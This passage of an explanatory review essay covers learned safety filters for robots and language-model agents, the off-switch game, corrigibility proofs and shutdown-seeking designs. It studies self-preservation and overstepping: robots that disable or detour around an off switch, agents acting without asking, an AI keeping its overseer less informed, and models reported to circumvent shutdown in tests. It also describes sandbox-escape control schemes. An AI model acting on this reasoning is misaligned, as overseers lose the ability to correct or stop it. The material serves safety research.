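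V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards. Then n moves before the failure, V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive when the failure is at least 69 moves away, so even a perfectly trained filter would rate a system that is certain to fail as safe. A threshold above zero reduces the problem. Nakamura and colleagues allowed an action only if its predicted value exceeded 0.4 in a simulated lifting task and 0.3 on a real robot, although they chose positive thresholds to account for numerical errors and delays.

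The filters still prevented many failures. In a simulation of a car avoiding an obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues started the car from 250 states in which an exact controller could guarantee safety. The filter, which used images and the car's heading, kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, compared with 246 for a learned filter that received the car's true position. In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% and raised safe completions from 64% to 80%. In one test sequence, the filter's value function predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, while the classifier on its own detected a failure only at step 28.

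When a real robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles, the filter reduced the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%, based on 15 runs with the filter and 15 without. In three of the four remaining spills, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a better-trained lifting strategy that rarely spilled anything. Nakamura and colleagues also used it to override a human operator who pulled the bag up too sharply. This reverses the roles in Bajcsy and Fisac's game, where the filter corrects the AI and takes the human's actions as given.

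### Why the learned filters fail

The filter that worked on Skittles bags did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held sweets of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model could not predict how the new bags would move. Their new appearance was probably not the main problem, because the filter also worked on Skittles bags in new colours.

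Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too confident. When the simulated car's data contained no right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found overconfidence, the more dangerous error, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their simulated car had to avoid two regions, but its training data never showed it entering one of them. The world model predicted that a car in that region would jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction could fail to brake.

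To address this, Seo and colleagues train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. They set the disagreement threshold using data the world model had not trained on, so that a chosen proportion of familiar situations would fall below it. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the resulting filter avoided hazards missing from the training data. However, the calibration limits only false alarms and cannot bound the share of unfamiliar hazards that the filter misses, because the engineers have no examples of those hazards to count.

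Some hazards are familiar but invisible to the robot's sensors. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. In 20 trials, the robot always lifted the pan in time when its filter used both ordinary and infrared cameras, but failed 85% of the time when the filter used only the ordinary camera. Classification accuracy would have been a poor predictor of these failures. A simple classifier could label ordinary images as safe or unsafe with 87% accuracy, but the images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80% for infrared.

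In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor added, the model made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues improved the camera-only filters by using the extra sensors during training and making the filters more cautious where predictions were poor, but the filters then intervened more often than necessary.

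Overall error rates can hide this kind of blindness. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a ball in a maze with a block that appears only in camera images. The paper calibrates three filters to accept the same small share of all hazards. A filter whose internal state no longer represented the block still met this limit but accepted a much larger share of the hazards that the block caused. Bajcsy and Fisac expect statistical assurances to be the best available for learned systems in the foreseeable future, but a filter can meet a limit on its average error rate while missing nearly every hazard of one kind.

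The training method can cause errors too. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted filters that adjust a robot's action smoothly instead of suddenly switching to the fallback. A smooth filter needs accurate values for the actions the robot would normally choose, but they found that value functions trained only on the fallback's behaviour were inaccurate for those actions.

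### Guardrails for language-model agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to agents that act through text. Existing guardrails mostly block outputs they classify as unacceptable. Blocking doesn't help when a car is heading for an obstacle, because doing nothing also leads to a crash. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to predict whether the agent could still avoid failure and to supply a safer action if it could not.

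In a driving simulation described to the agent in text, ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs. General-purpose models without training for the task, including GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, failed in 59.4% to 76.8%. A version of the guardrail with access to the car's exact position failed in 13.2%, so most of ReGuard's failures may come from the difficulty of the task. ReGuard's monitor was still overconfident, and flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback would fail to recover.

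Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could stop the simulation just before a crash. When they gave it a fallback strategy instead, success hardly improved because its warnings came too late for steering to help.

In the second test, a shopping agent had to bring a basket's total under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five, only two fewer.

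The third test comes closest to Bajcsy and Fisac's game, because the AI could only advise a driver, played by another language model. ReGuard received the correct steering action and had to persuade the driver to take it. When it intervened only at dangerous moments, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver. With a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent, they fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%, even though this driver was not an adversary looking for the worst possible response.

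Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Training also required a simulator that could compute the real consequences of each action, and few such simulators exist for agents that write emails or manage files.

### Harm without an agreed measure

A car's distance from an obstacle is easy to measure, but there is no agreed measure of the equivalent margin for a conversation, which is how close it is to harming someone. The exact game does not need one if observations are not random, because the maximal safe set then depends only on where the margin is negative. Doubling every margin, for example, doubles the values but leaves their signs unchanged. Designers still have to agree on which outcomes count as failures.

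Learned filters lose some of this advantage because discounting mixes margins from different times. If the failure in the earlier calculation had a margin of −9 instead of −1, the value would be 1 − 10γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the filter would rate the doomed system as safe only when the failure was at least 230 moves away, instead of 69. The number a designer assigns to the severity of a failure, even if arbitrary, therefore affects how far ahead the filter can detect it.

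Bajcsy and Fisac respond to the problem of specifying failure by identifying four sources that designers can use. Society can set explicit rules, and a language model may already have learned common-sense hazards, such as metal in a microwave. Individual users can state needs such as a severe allergy, and the AI may infer others from their behaviour. The evidence they give for the common-sense source is a few conversations in which GPT-4 identified household hazards, which they call anecdotal. Pandya and colleagues' driving test gives reason for caution, because GPT-5, on its minimal setting, correctly labelled 92% of unsafe actions but only 2% of safe ones, so a filter using that monitor would override almost every action.

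The reply is more convincing for harms with visible consequences. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes instead of words, so the shopping agent's margin is the budget minus the cost of the basket. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a robot filter that accepts a new constraint at run time as an example image, which would let different users set different limits. Psychological harm can't be specified by an image or a budget, and may appear only long after the conversation.

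People also disagree about which harms matter. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a lump might be cancer. A frank answer may cause severe distress, and a reassuring one may delay treatment. If the designer counts both harms as failures and the game allows both reactions, the chatbot may have no safe answer. Solving the game would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to decide which harm to risk.

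## The off-switch game

The off-switch game assumes that a person who reaches for the switch probably has a reason, whereas a safety filter allows for the worst she might do, whatever she wants. A robot that shares her payoff can therefore treat her decision as evidence about that payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the game to find out when this evidence gives the robot an incentive to keep its off switch working.

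### Three moves and a shared payoff

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or bypassing her in some other way. It can announce the action and wait, in which case she either lets it proceed or switches it off. It can also switch itself off. Being off is worth 0, and both players always receive the same payoff:

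| The robot's move | She would let it proceed | She would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The helper in the clean-up job plays this game, with U = 4 for a harmless list and U = −8 for a harmful one.

Researchers call games of this kind assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds two principles to the shared objective. The robot starts out uncertain about the human's preferences, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty reflects the fact that people can rarely write down everything they want from a complex system. The robot can also be uncertain about facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly might still lack a fact she has, and choose something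 she knows to be disastrous.

### Why waiting is never worse

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot proceed when the action is worth U. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

E stands for an average over the robot's beliefs. A rational human lets the robot proceed exactly when U is zero or more.

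To prove that Δ is never negative with such a human, split the average value of the action into two parts. Let G be the contribution of the cases where U is positive, and L the size of the contribution of the cases where U is negative. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because she allows every good action and stops every harmful one. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so

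Δ = min{L, G}

Neither number can be negative. If the robot assigns some probability to both good and harmful outcomes, both numbers are positive and waiting is strictly the best move.

In a constructed example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Then G = 7 and L = 6. Acting at once yields 1 on average and waiting for a rational human yields 7, so the incentive to wait is 6.

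Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one about the value of information. In the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967, an agent that maximises its average payoff never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, from which the robot learns whether U is positive or negative.

This works only if her decision depends on U. If the operator approves lists at random, for example, the clean-up agent does better by deleting at once. The human also has to know U. When each side has information the other lacks, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), it may not work even if the human is rational.

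### How much human error the incentive survives

Suppose the human in the constructed example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so waiting has an expected value of 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 6/13, or about 46%.

The robot puts up with such a poor judge because it is so unsure itself. In general, if acting is better than switching off, waiting is best as long as e is below L/(G + L). That fraction shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

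| Probability that the action is worth +10 rather than −20 | Acting at once | Waiting for a rational human | Incentive to wait | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

People usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5 in the constructed example, the human wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one only 2% of the time, and waiting is still worth about 6.1. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that if the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

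Beyond that threshold, overriding the human may be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. A designer who wanted deference anyway could make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. In their calculations, however, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot with excessive doubts fails to pick out good actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

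The assumptions of normal beliefs and exponentially rare mistakes are convenient, but they may not hold for real people and robots. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues drop both assumptions and show that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and of the human's irrationality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* objects that their irrational human tries to minimise her own payoff, which is rarely how people go wrong. The objection is fair as psychology, but it doesn't change the result in the constructed example, because a human who sabotages herself with probability e and is otherwise rational also gives the robot 7 − 13e for waiting.

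That paper raises a subtler problem with errors. Someone who has to choose between two options she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always rank them will attribute the reversal to irrationality and have less reason to defer to her. Developers who train language models on human preferences often force this kind of choice by asking people which of two answers is better without letting them decline. The paper proposes allowing the person's preferences to be incomplete, so that for some pairs neither option is better and the two are not equally good either.

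### When asking has a cost

In the original game, the robot can ask the human without penalty. If interrupting the human carries a penalty c, waiting remains best only while c is smaller than Δ. With a penalty of 1, the robot in the table that is 70% sure still waits, but the one that is 99% sure acts without asking.

*The Oversight Game* includes such costs in the reward that the AI and the human share. In one of its simulations, asking lowers the reward by 0.1, overseeing lowers it by another 0.1, and an unsafe action lowers it by 50. In a single step, oversight that prevents an unsafe action is therefore worthwhile when the probability of that action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The paper also proves that if any pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, the pair that does so with the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce that penalty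 by changing strategy alone without risking an unsafe action.

A robot that skips questions of this sort may be doing what the human wants, since the interruption burdens her too. But the robot decides whether to ask using its own estimate of the danger. An overconfident robot underestimates L, so it stops asking in the cases where she would have corrected it.

### A robot with a mistake in its reward function

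A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this possibility with a robot that chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind assistance games.) The human knows the risky route's value and recommends a route. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function. In the tenth, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54.

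The faulty robot calculates that the risky route is better in both cases, so it ignores the recommendation. The human then loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No strategy of hers can offset this, because the payoff in any game is at most 2. An off switch on the risky route doesn't help either. The faulty robot's L, as defined above, is zero, so it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

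Carey then hard-codes the robot to stop when the human tells it to. The human can now recommend the safe route every time and switch off any robot that takes the other one, which earns her 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if the robot can find a detour around the place where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down stops the robot from taking the detour but makes robots that work properly shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by carrying on makes the robot indifferent between shutting down and continuing, but then the smallest benefit from the detour, such as reusing the switch's parts, will make the robot take it.

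This is consistent with the proofs about deference, which assume that the robot updates correctly from a correct model. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed. A designer could respond by also making the robot uncertain about its own reward function, or by testing whether its model predicts what people ask for, as Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. Carey answers that a robot that allows for some kinds of error will still resist correction of the others, and that reasoning over every possible error is intractable. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified module. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Milli and colleagues consider it a feature that a robot weighs a shutdown order as evidence, while Carey considers it a bug.

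The two sides are concerned with different failures. A robot that sometimes disobeys serves people better if their judgment is worse than its own, but if the robot's model is wrong, disobedience removes the last chance to discover the error.

### Agents that avoid learning, and people who send the wrong signal

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds that Good's theorem covers only agents that maximise their expected payoff and are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may decline free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that suspects it will update wrongly may also decline, and its suspicion is reasonable because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

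Designers could decide not to build risk-averse agents, but Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want assistants that respect this. The doubt about updating is harder to avoid, because every physical system updates only approximately. It is unclear how often this doubt would lead a robot to refuse a question in practice, and Neth gives no estimate.

In his other argument, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice, and believes the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. If her answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The formula L/(G + L) gives the same figure, since G = 40.5 and L = 0.5.

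Suppose the error rate is 2%. When Rob hears "no", the answer is right about 84% of the time. The booking still has a positive average value for Rob, because Alice loses 45 on average from a mistaken refusal and avoids a loss of only 5 from a correct one. Rob is willing to hear her answer and then decide for itself, which satisfies Good's theorem, but it refuses to be bound by her answer. In the original game, hearing the answer and being bound by it lead to the same result, because the robot would always choose to follow a rational human's answer.

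Neth agrees that Rob is right to book if Rob's beliefs are reasonable. But designers turned to the off-switch game because they could not trust themselves to specify the right reward function, and they have no better reason to trust themselves to specify the right prior beliefs. Neth also considers a higher-stakes version in which Rob is confident about a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. Even if deference failed only rarely, a single failure of this kind could be irreversible.

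Neth's criticism refutes the claim that a robot will always defer, but not the weaker claim that a robot with well-founded doubts will defer to a fairly reliable person. The error rates in the table show how much doubt and reliability this requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The human is the robot's only source of information in their game, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

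### Two agents under one manager

Developers increasingly run several agents at once, and Agrawal and colleagues show that agents that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when they act together. In their example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or ask her. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the joint payoff is the average of what each would earn alone, weighted by budget share. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly, with β = 1.

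If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to ask. If both ask, the first agent expects 0.39 and the second 0.40. But the first expects 0.41 from launching while the second asks, so it launches. The second then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and by their own estimates it gives the first agent −0.10 and the second 0.10. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

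The problem does not arise if the payoffs of the two actions add up, because the other agent then contributes the same amount whether the first agent asks or launches. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agents then defer as a group exactly when each would defer alone. Small departures from additivity are enough to break this result. With σ = 1 and β = 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action defers, because the limit is 0.5. If the two actions together produce a bonus of 0.15, the agent's own contribution rises to 0.55 whenever the other agent acts, and it stops deferring.

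With a perfectly rational manager, though, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues state this for agents that know every payoff, but it also holds for uncertain agents. Waiting is no worse under any possible set of payoffs, so it is no worse on average, whatever the agents believe. The group can therefore fail only if the human is fallible. The advertising example also requires agents that know they disagree about the campaigns and don't revise their estimates. Agrawal and colleagues leave open what happens if the agents can share evidence.

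In an earlier two-agent version, from *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), an agent could become more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. This happened when the agents were unsure whether their best moves depended on each other, so intuitions from the game with one robot are a poor guide here.

### When more autonomy for the AI cannot hurt the human

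*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions and proves a different kind of guarantee. The guarantee applies to potential games, in which all players share a single function Φ such that whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's strategy.

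Suppose the AI gains by acting alone in some situation where it used to ask. The AI's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's strategy. That strategy hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen. The human's value is Φ plus a term that depends on the AI's strategy. Under what the paper calls the ask-burden assumption, this term does not fall when the AI asks less often, so her value cannot have fallen. The assumption excludes a human who benefits from the questions themselves, for instance because they keep her informed.

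The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, but this makes the theorem trivial, since anything that raises the AI's value then raises the human's by definition. The guarantee weakens when the rewards are only nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the AI can lower the human's value by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so a small difference at each step can allow a large total loss. The paper sensibly treats its conditions as specifications for designers to meet, since an AI with an unrelated goal would have no reason to satisfy them.

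### Preferences that leave shutdown alone

Some designers would rather change what the robot wants than rely on its uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* summarises a difficulty with this approach, as formulated by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. A robot that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. A robot that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

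Agrawal and colleagues mention a possible solution in which the agent has incomplete preferences. It prefers one course of events to another only if both have the same length. For example, it would prefer making ten sales before a noon shutdown to making five, but it would have no preference between a noon shutdown and an evening one. This differs from the indifference that Carey criticised. An indifferent robot takes the detour if it offers even a small bonus, while a robot that cannot compare the two lengths need not prefer the longer course even with the bonus. The second robot still needs a rule for choosing between options it cannot compare, and whether it leaves the button alone depends on that rule.

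Another approach ranks goals in strict order, so that no amount of success at a lower goal can make up for any failure at a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* puts obedience to a shutdown instruction at the top. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that some ordering of this kind is unavoidable. Its agents can take an action that permanently sets all later rewards to a constant more than twice the highest normal reward, and an agent that simply adds up its rewards has a strong incentive to take it. The paper proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) in every environment that includes such an action, an off switch and a catastrophic action. It therefore uses several reward functions and gives the one for the task the lowest priority.

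Under strict priority, if nearly every action slightly changes the chance that a shutdown instruction will fail, the robot must always pick the action that makes failure least likely, so its task hardly ever influences what it does. A designer can make the robot ignore differences below some threshold, but then has to choose the threshold, and many small risks may add up.

### An AI that wants to be turned off

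*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had discussed shutdown-seeking AI in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson later developed the idea further. The shutdown goal works like a safety valve, because an AI too weak to reach the shutdown button does its useful work instead, while one strong enough to be dangerous turns itself off.

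Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with the button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as developers can make it, and the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it. For example, developers who fear that the AI might gain unrestricted web access could set up a public page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. Those who fear manipulation could let the AI out of the inner sandbox if it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating the staff.

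Conitzer sets out the assumptions needed to prove that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI between the two levels before they build a stronger one. That AI must go straight to the button, and the developers must then stop. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses the theorem mainly to make them explicit.

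The proposal avoids a weakness of the off-switch game because it does not need a human who can tell when an AI should be off. It does need developers to accept the outcome when the AI turns itself off, and they may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. An AI that aims to shut down might also do so in a destructive way, or first change the world in other ways to ensure that it stays off. By Thornley's argument, it has a reason to make people press the button, which it might do by behaving alarmingly. Conitzer's defence is to make the harmless route to shutdown the quickest. He also worries that society could come to depend on an AI that one day escapes the inner sandbox and turns itself off.

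Developers would have to instil this goal through training, and Conitzer warns that they may end up with a system that appears to pursue it in every evaluation but does something else elsewhere. The off-switch theorem faces the same difficulty, because it describes an agent built to maximise the human's payoff, and no known training method guarantees such an agent. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture, the basis of current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising an average payoff. In tests, some of these models have circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If training instead produced a robot with the payoff of the rival in the clean-up job, which counts every completed action alike, the robot's calculation would not depend on U. Waiting could then never raise its payoff, however unsure it was about what the human wanted.

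## What each side knows about the other

A robot that shares the human's payoff can still have a reason to bypass her if it knows something she does not. The off-switch theorem excludes this case by assuming that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* keeps the robot's three moves, the shared payoff and the rational human, but lets each player observe only part of the situation.

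### The File Deletion Game

A woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. These are also equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it has. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or drop the job. If the code runs, both players receive the payoff in the table, and otherwise both receive 0:

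| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, saying yes would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (5 − 1)/4 = 1.

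With legacy code, her rule makes her refuse on version 1.0, where the code would work, and agree on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking is then worth −0.5 on average, while running the code without asking is worth 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. A perfectly cooperative assistant will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

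The AI does so only because it cannot tell her what it has seen. If it could name the type of code, it could always ask, and she would approve only the matching cases, for a payoff of 2. The paper proves that an AI that can report everything it has observed loses nothing by always waiting. An agent built on a language model can easily write "this is legacy code", but it is harder for it to report everything it saw in ten thousand files to someone who will read two lines.

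Giving an AI a limited set of messages can make it defer to the human less often. Suppose the AI could face any of three situations. If it can't send messages, it might do best to defer in all three. If it has two possible messages, it might use them for the two rare situations in which the human most needs the details, and act alone in the common one. A third message would let it defer in all three again.

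### Who should have the last word

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* calls a player's observations redundant if they give no information about the state of the world beyond what the other player has observed. If the AI's observations are redundant, some optimal pair of strategies has the AI always wait, and if the human's are redundant, some optimal pair has it never wait. Neither result requires a player to know everything about the state of the world. For example, an assistant that has read only the summary of a report can leave the decision to someone who has read the whole report, even if the report omits important facts. The paper points out that the robot's observations in the original off-switch game are also redundant.

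The result for redundant human observations is less reassuring, because a capable AI may well have more sensors than its overseer and process their data faster. The main obstacle to applying it is that the overseer may know something relevant about her own preferences that the AI does not, in which case her observations are not redundant. If the AI knew that too, it could still ask her whenever it had already found the action to be good, but her approval would be a formality, since she could safely say yes every time.

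One might expect the AI to wait more often as the human learns more. A variant of the File Deletion Game shows that this can fail. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, running either type of code loses on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she agrees. The assistant's best strategy is to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1.

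Once she sees the full number, she can agree to code B on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0, which avoids the loss of 5. But she still cannot see the type of code, so she would apply the same rule to code A, where it gives the wrong answer for both of the older versions. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and she gets to decide half as often as before.

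Telling the AI less can have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. Its fixes always help a novice, but because it sometimes introduces new bugs, they help an expert only when there are many to fix. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks her first unless there are many. One that can distinguish only "few" from "more than a few" asks only when there are few. If it also asked when there were more than a few, an expert would refuse its fixes whether there were some bugs or many, and under the example's payoffs, the loss from refusing when there are many outweighs the gain from refusing when there are some.

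Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff from optimal play. But it changes which cases the players can tell apart, so the AI may wait more or less often when both play optimally. Designers of real systems therefore cannot assume that a better dashboard for the operator will make the system ask more often.

The same reversals occur when the paper models a human who ignores what the AI's question implies. This model may be more realistic, since in experiments people who cannot coordinate beforehand usually reason only one or two steps ahead. For this human, extra information can also lower the payoff, so even an AI acting in her interests could have a reason to keep her less informed.

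By definition, an AI that bypasses the human in optimal play raises her payoff. This is dangerous if the payoff omits something she cares about, such as keeping the final say. The paper does not establish how often situations like its examples arise in practice, and it assumes that there is only one decision and that asking questions does not reduce the payoff.

### A human who can read the machine's strategy

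Players may also know something about each other's strategies. In Mehmet Ismail's "no-go theorem", which first circulated in 2022, only the human has this knowledge. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, argues that a general AI should achieve superhuman performance in every kind of game, including those in which the players' interests partly coincide. He then proves that four assumptions cannot all hold, although any three can: the human is rational, she has access to the machine's strategy, the machine cannot predict hers, and the machine is superhuman in this sense.

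To refute a claim about every game, one counterexample is enough. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each may either end the game or pass. Passing makes the total larger but lets the other player take the bigger share. A four-move version with illustrative payoffs has these outcomes:

| The game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
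| The first player takes at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The second player takes at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
| The first player takes at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
| The second player takes at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | 64 | 16 |

If the human moves first and can read the machine's plan, she gets more than the machine whatever the plan is. If it will take at move 4, she takes at move 3 and gets 16 to its 4. If it will take at move 2, she takes at move 1 and gets 4 to its 1. If it will never take, she passes throughout and gets 64 to its 16. If the machine could predict her plan instead, it could take just before she did. For example, if she planned to take at move 3, it would take at move 2 and get 8 to her 2.

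This reasoning holds only if the machine does not randomise, or if the human can foresee the result when it does. Suppose the machine passes at move 2 and then takes at move 4 with probability 80%. The human does best to pass at move 3, but she gets 19.2 on average while the machine gets 28.8, even though she has predicted its strategy correctly.

King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) makes the strong claim that artificial general intelligence cannot exist if the three assumptions about the human hold. That follows only under Ismail's definition. A system could outperform people in science, business and war and still fail the definition because someone who had read its program could beat it at the centipede game. Scoring more than the other player is also an odd measure of success when the players' interests partly coincide.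 The machine that never takes gets 48 less than the human, but its payoff of 16 is four times what it gets if it plans to take at move 4 and she takes first.

The assumptions about knowledge fit current AI systems poorly. Someone using a chatbot has no access to its strategy. Its developers have the complete program, but it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. If he is right, the access assumption fails for the machines that Ismail's theorem concerns, so the theorem places no limit on them.

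People may be predictable enough to give an AI system an advantage, even if it cannot foresee every move. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a deployed system can observe thousands of people making a choice that each of them may face only once. Even a small model of a person can be useful in narrow tasks, which is why Hajnorouzi and colleagues built one for their simulated driver.

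### Running a copy before deciding whether to trust it

Developers who cannot read a system's strategy can still run the system and watch what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's move this way. In its main example, Alice has savings of $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. If she declines to use it, neither gains anything.

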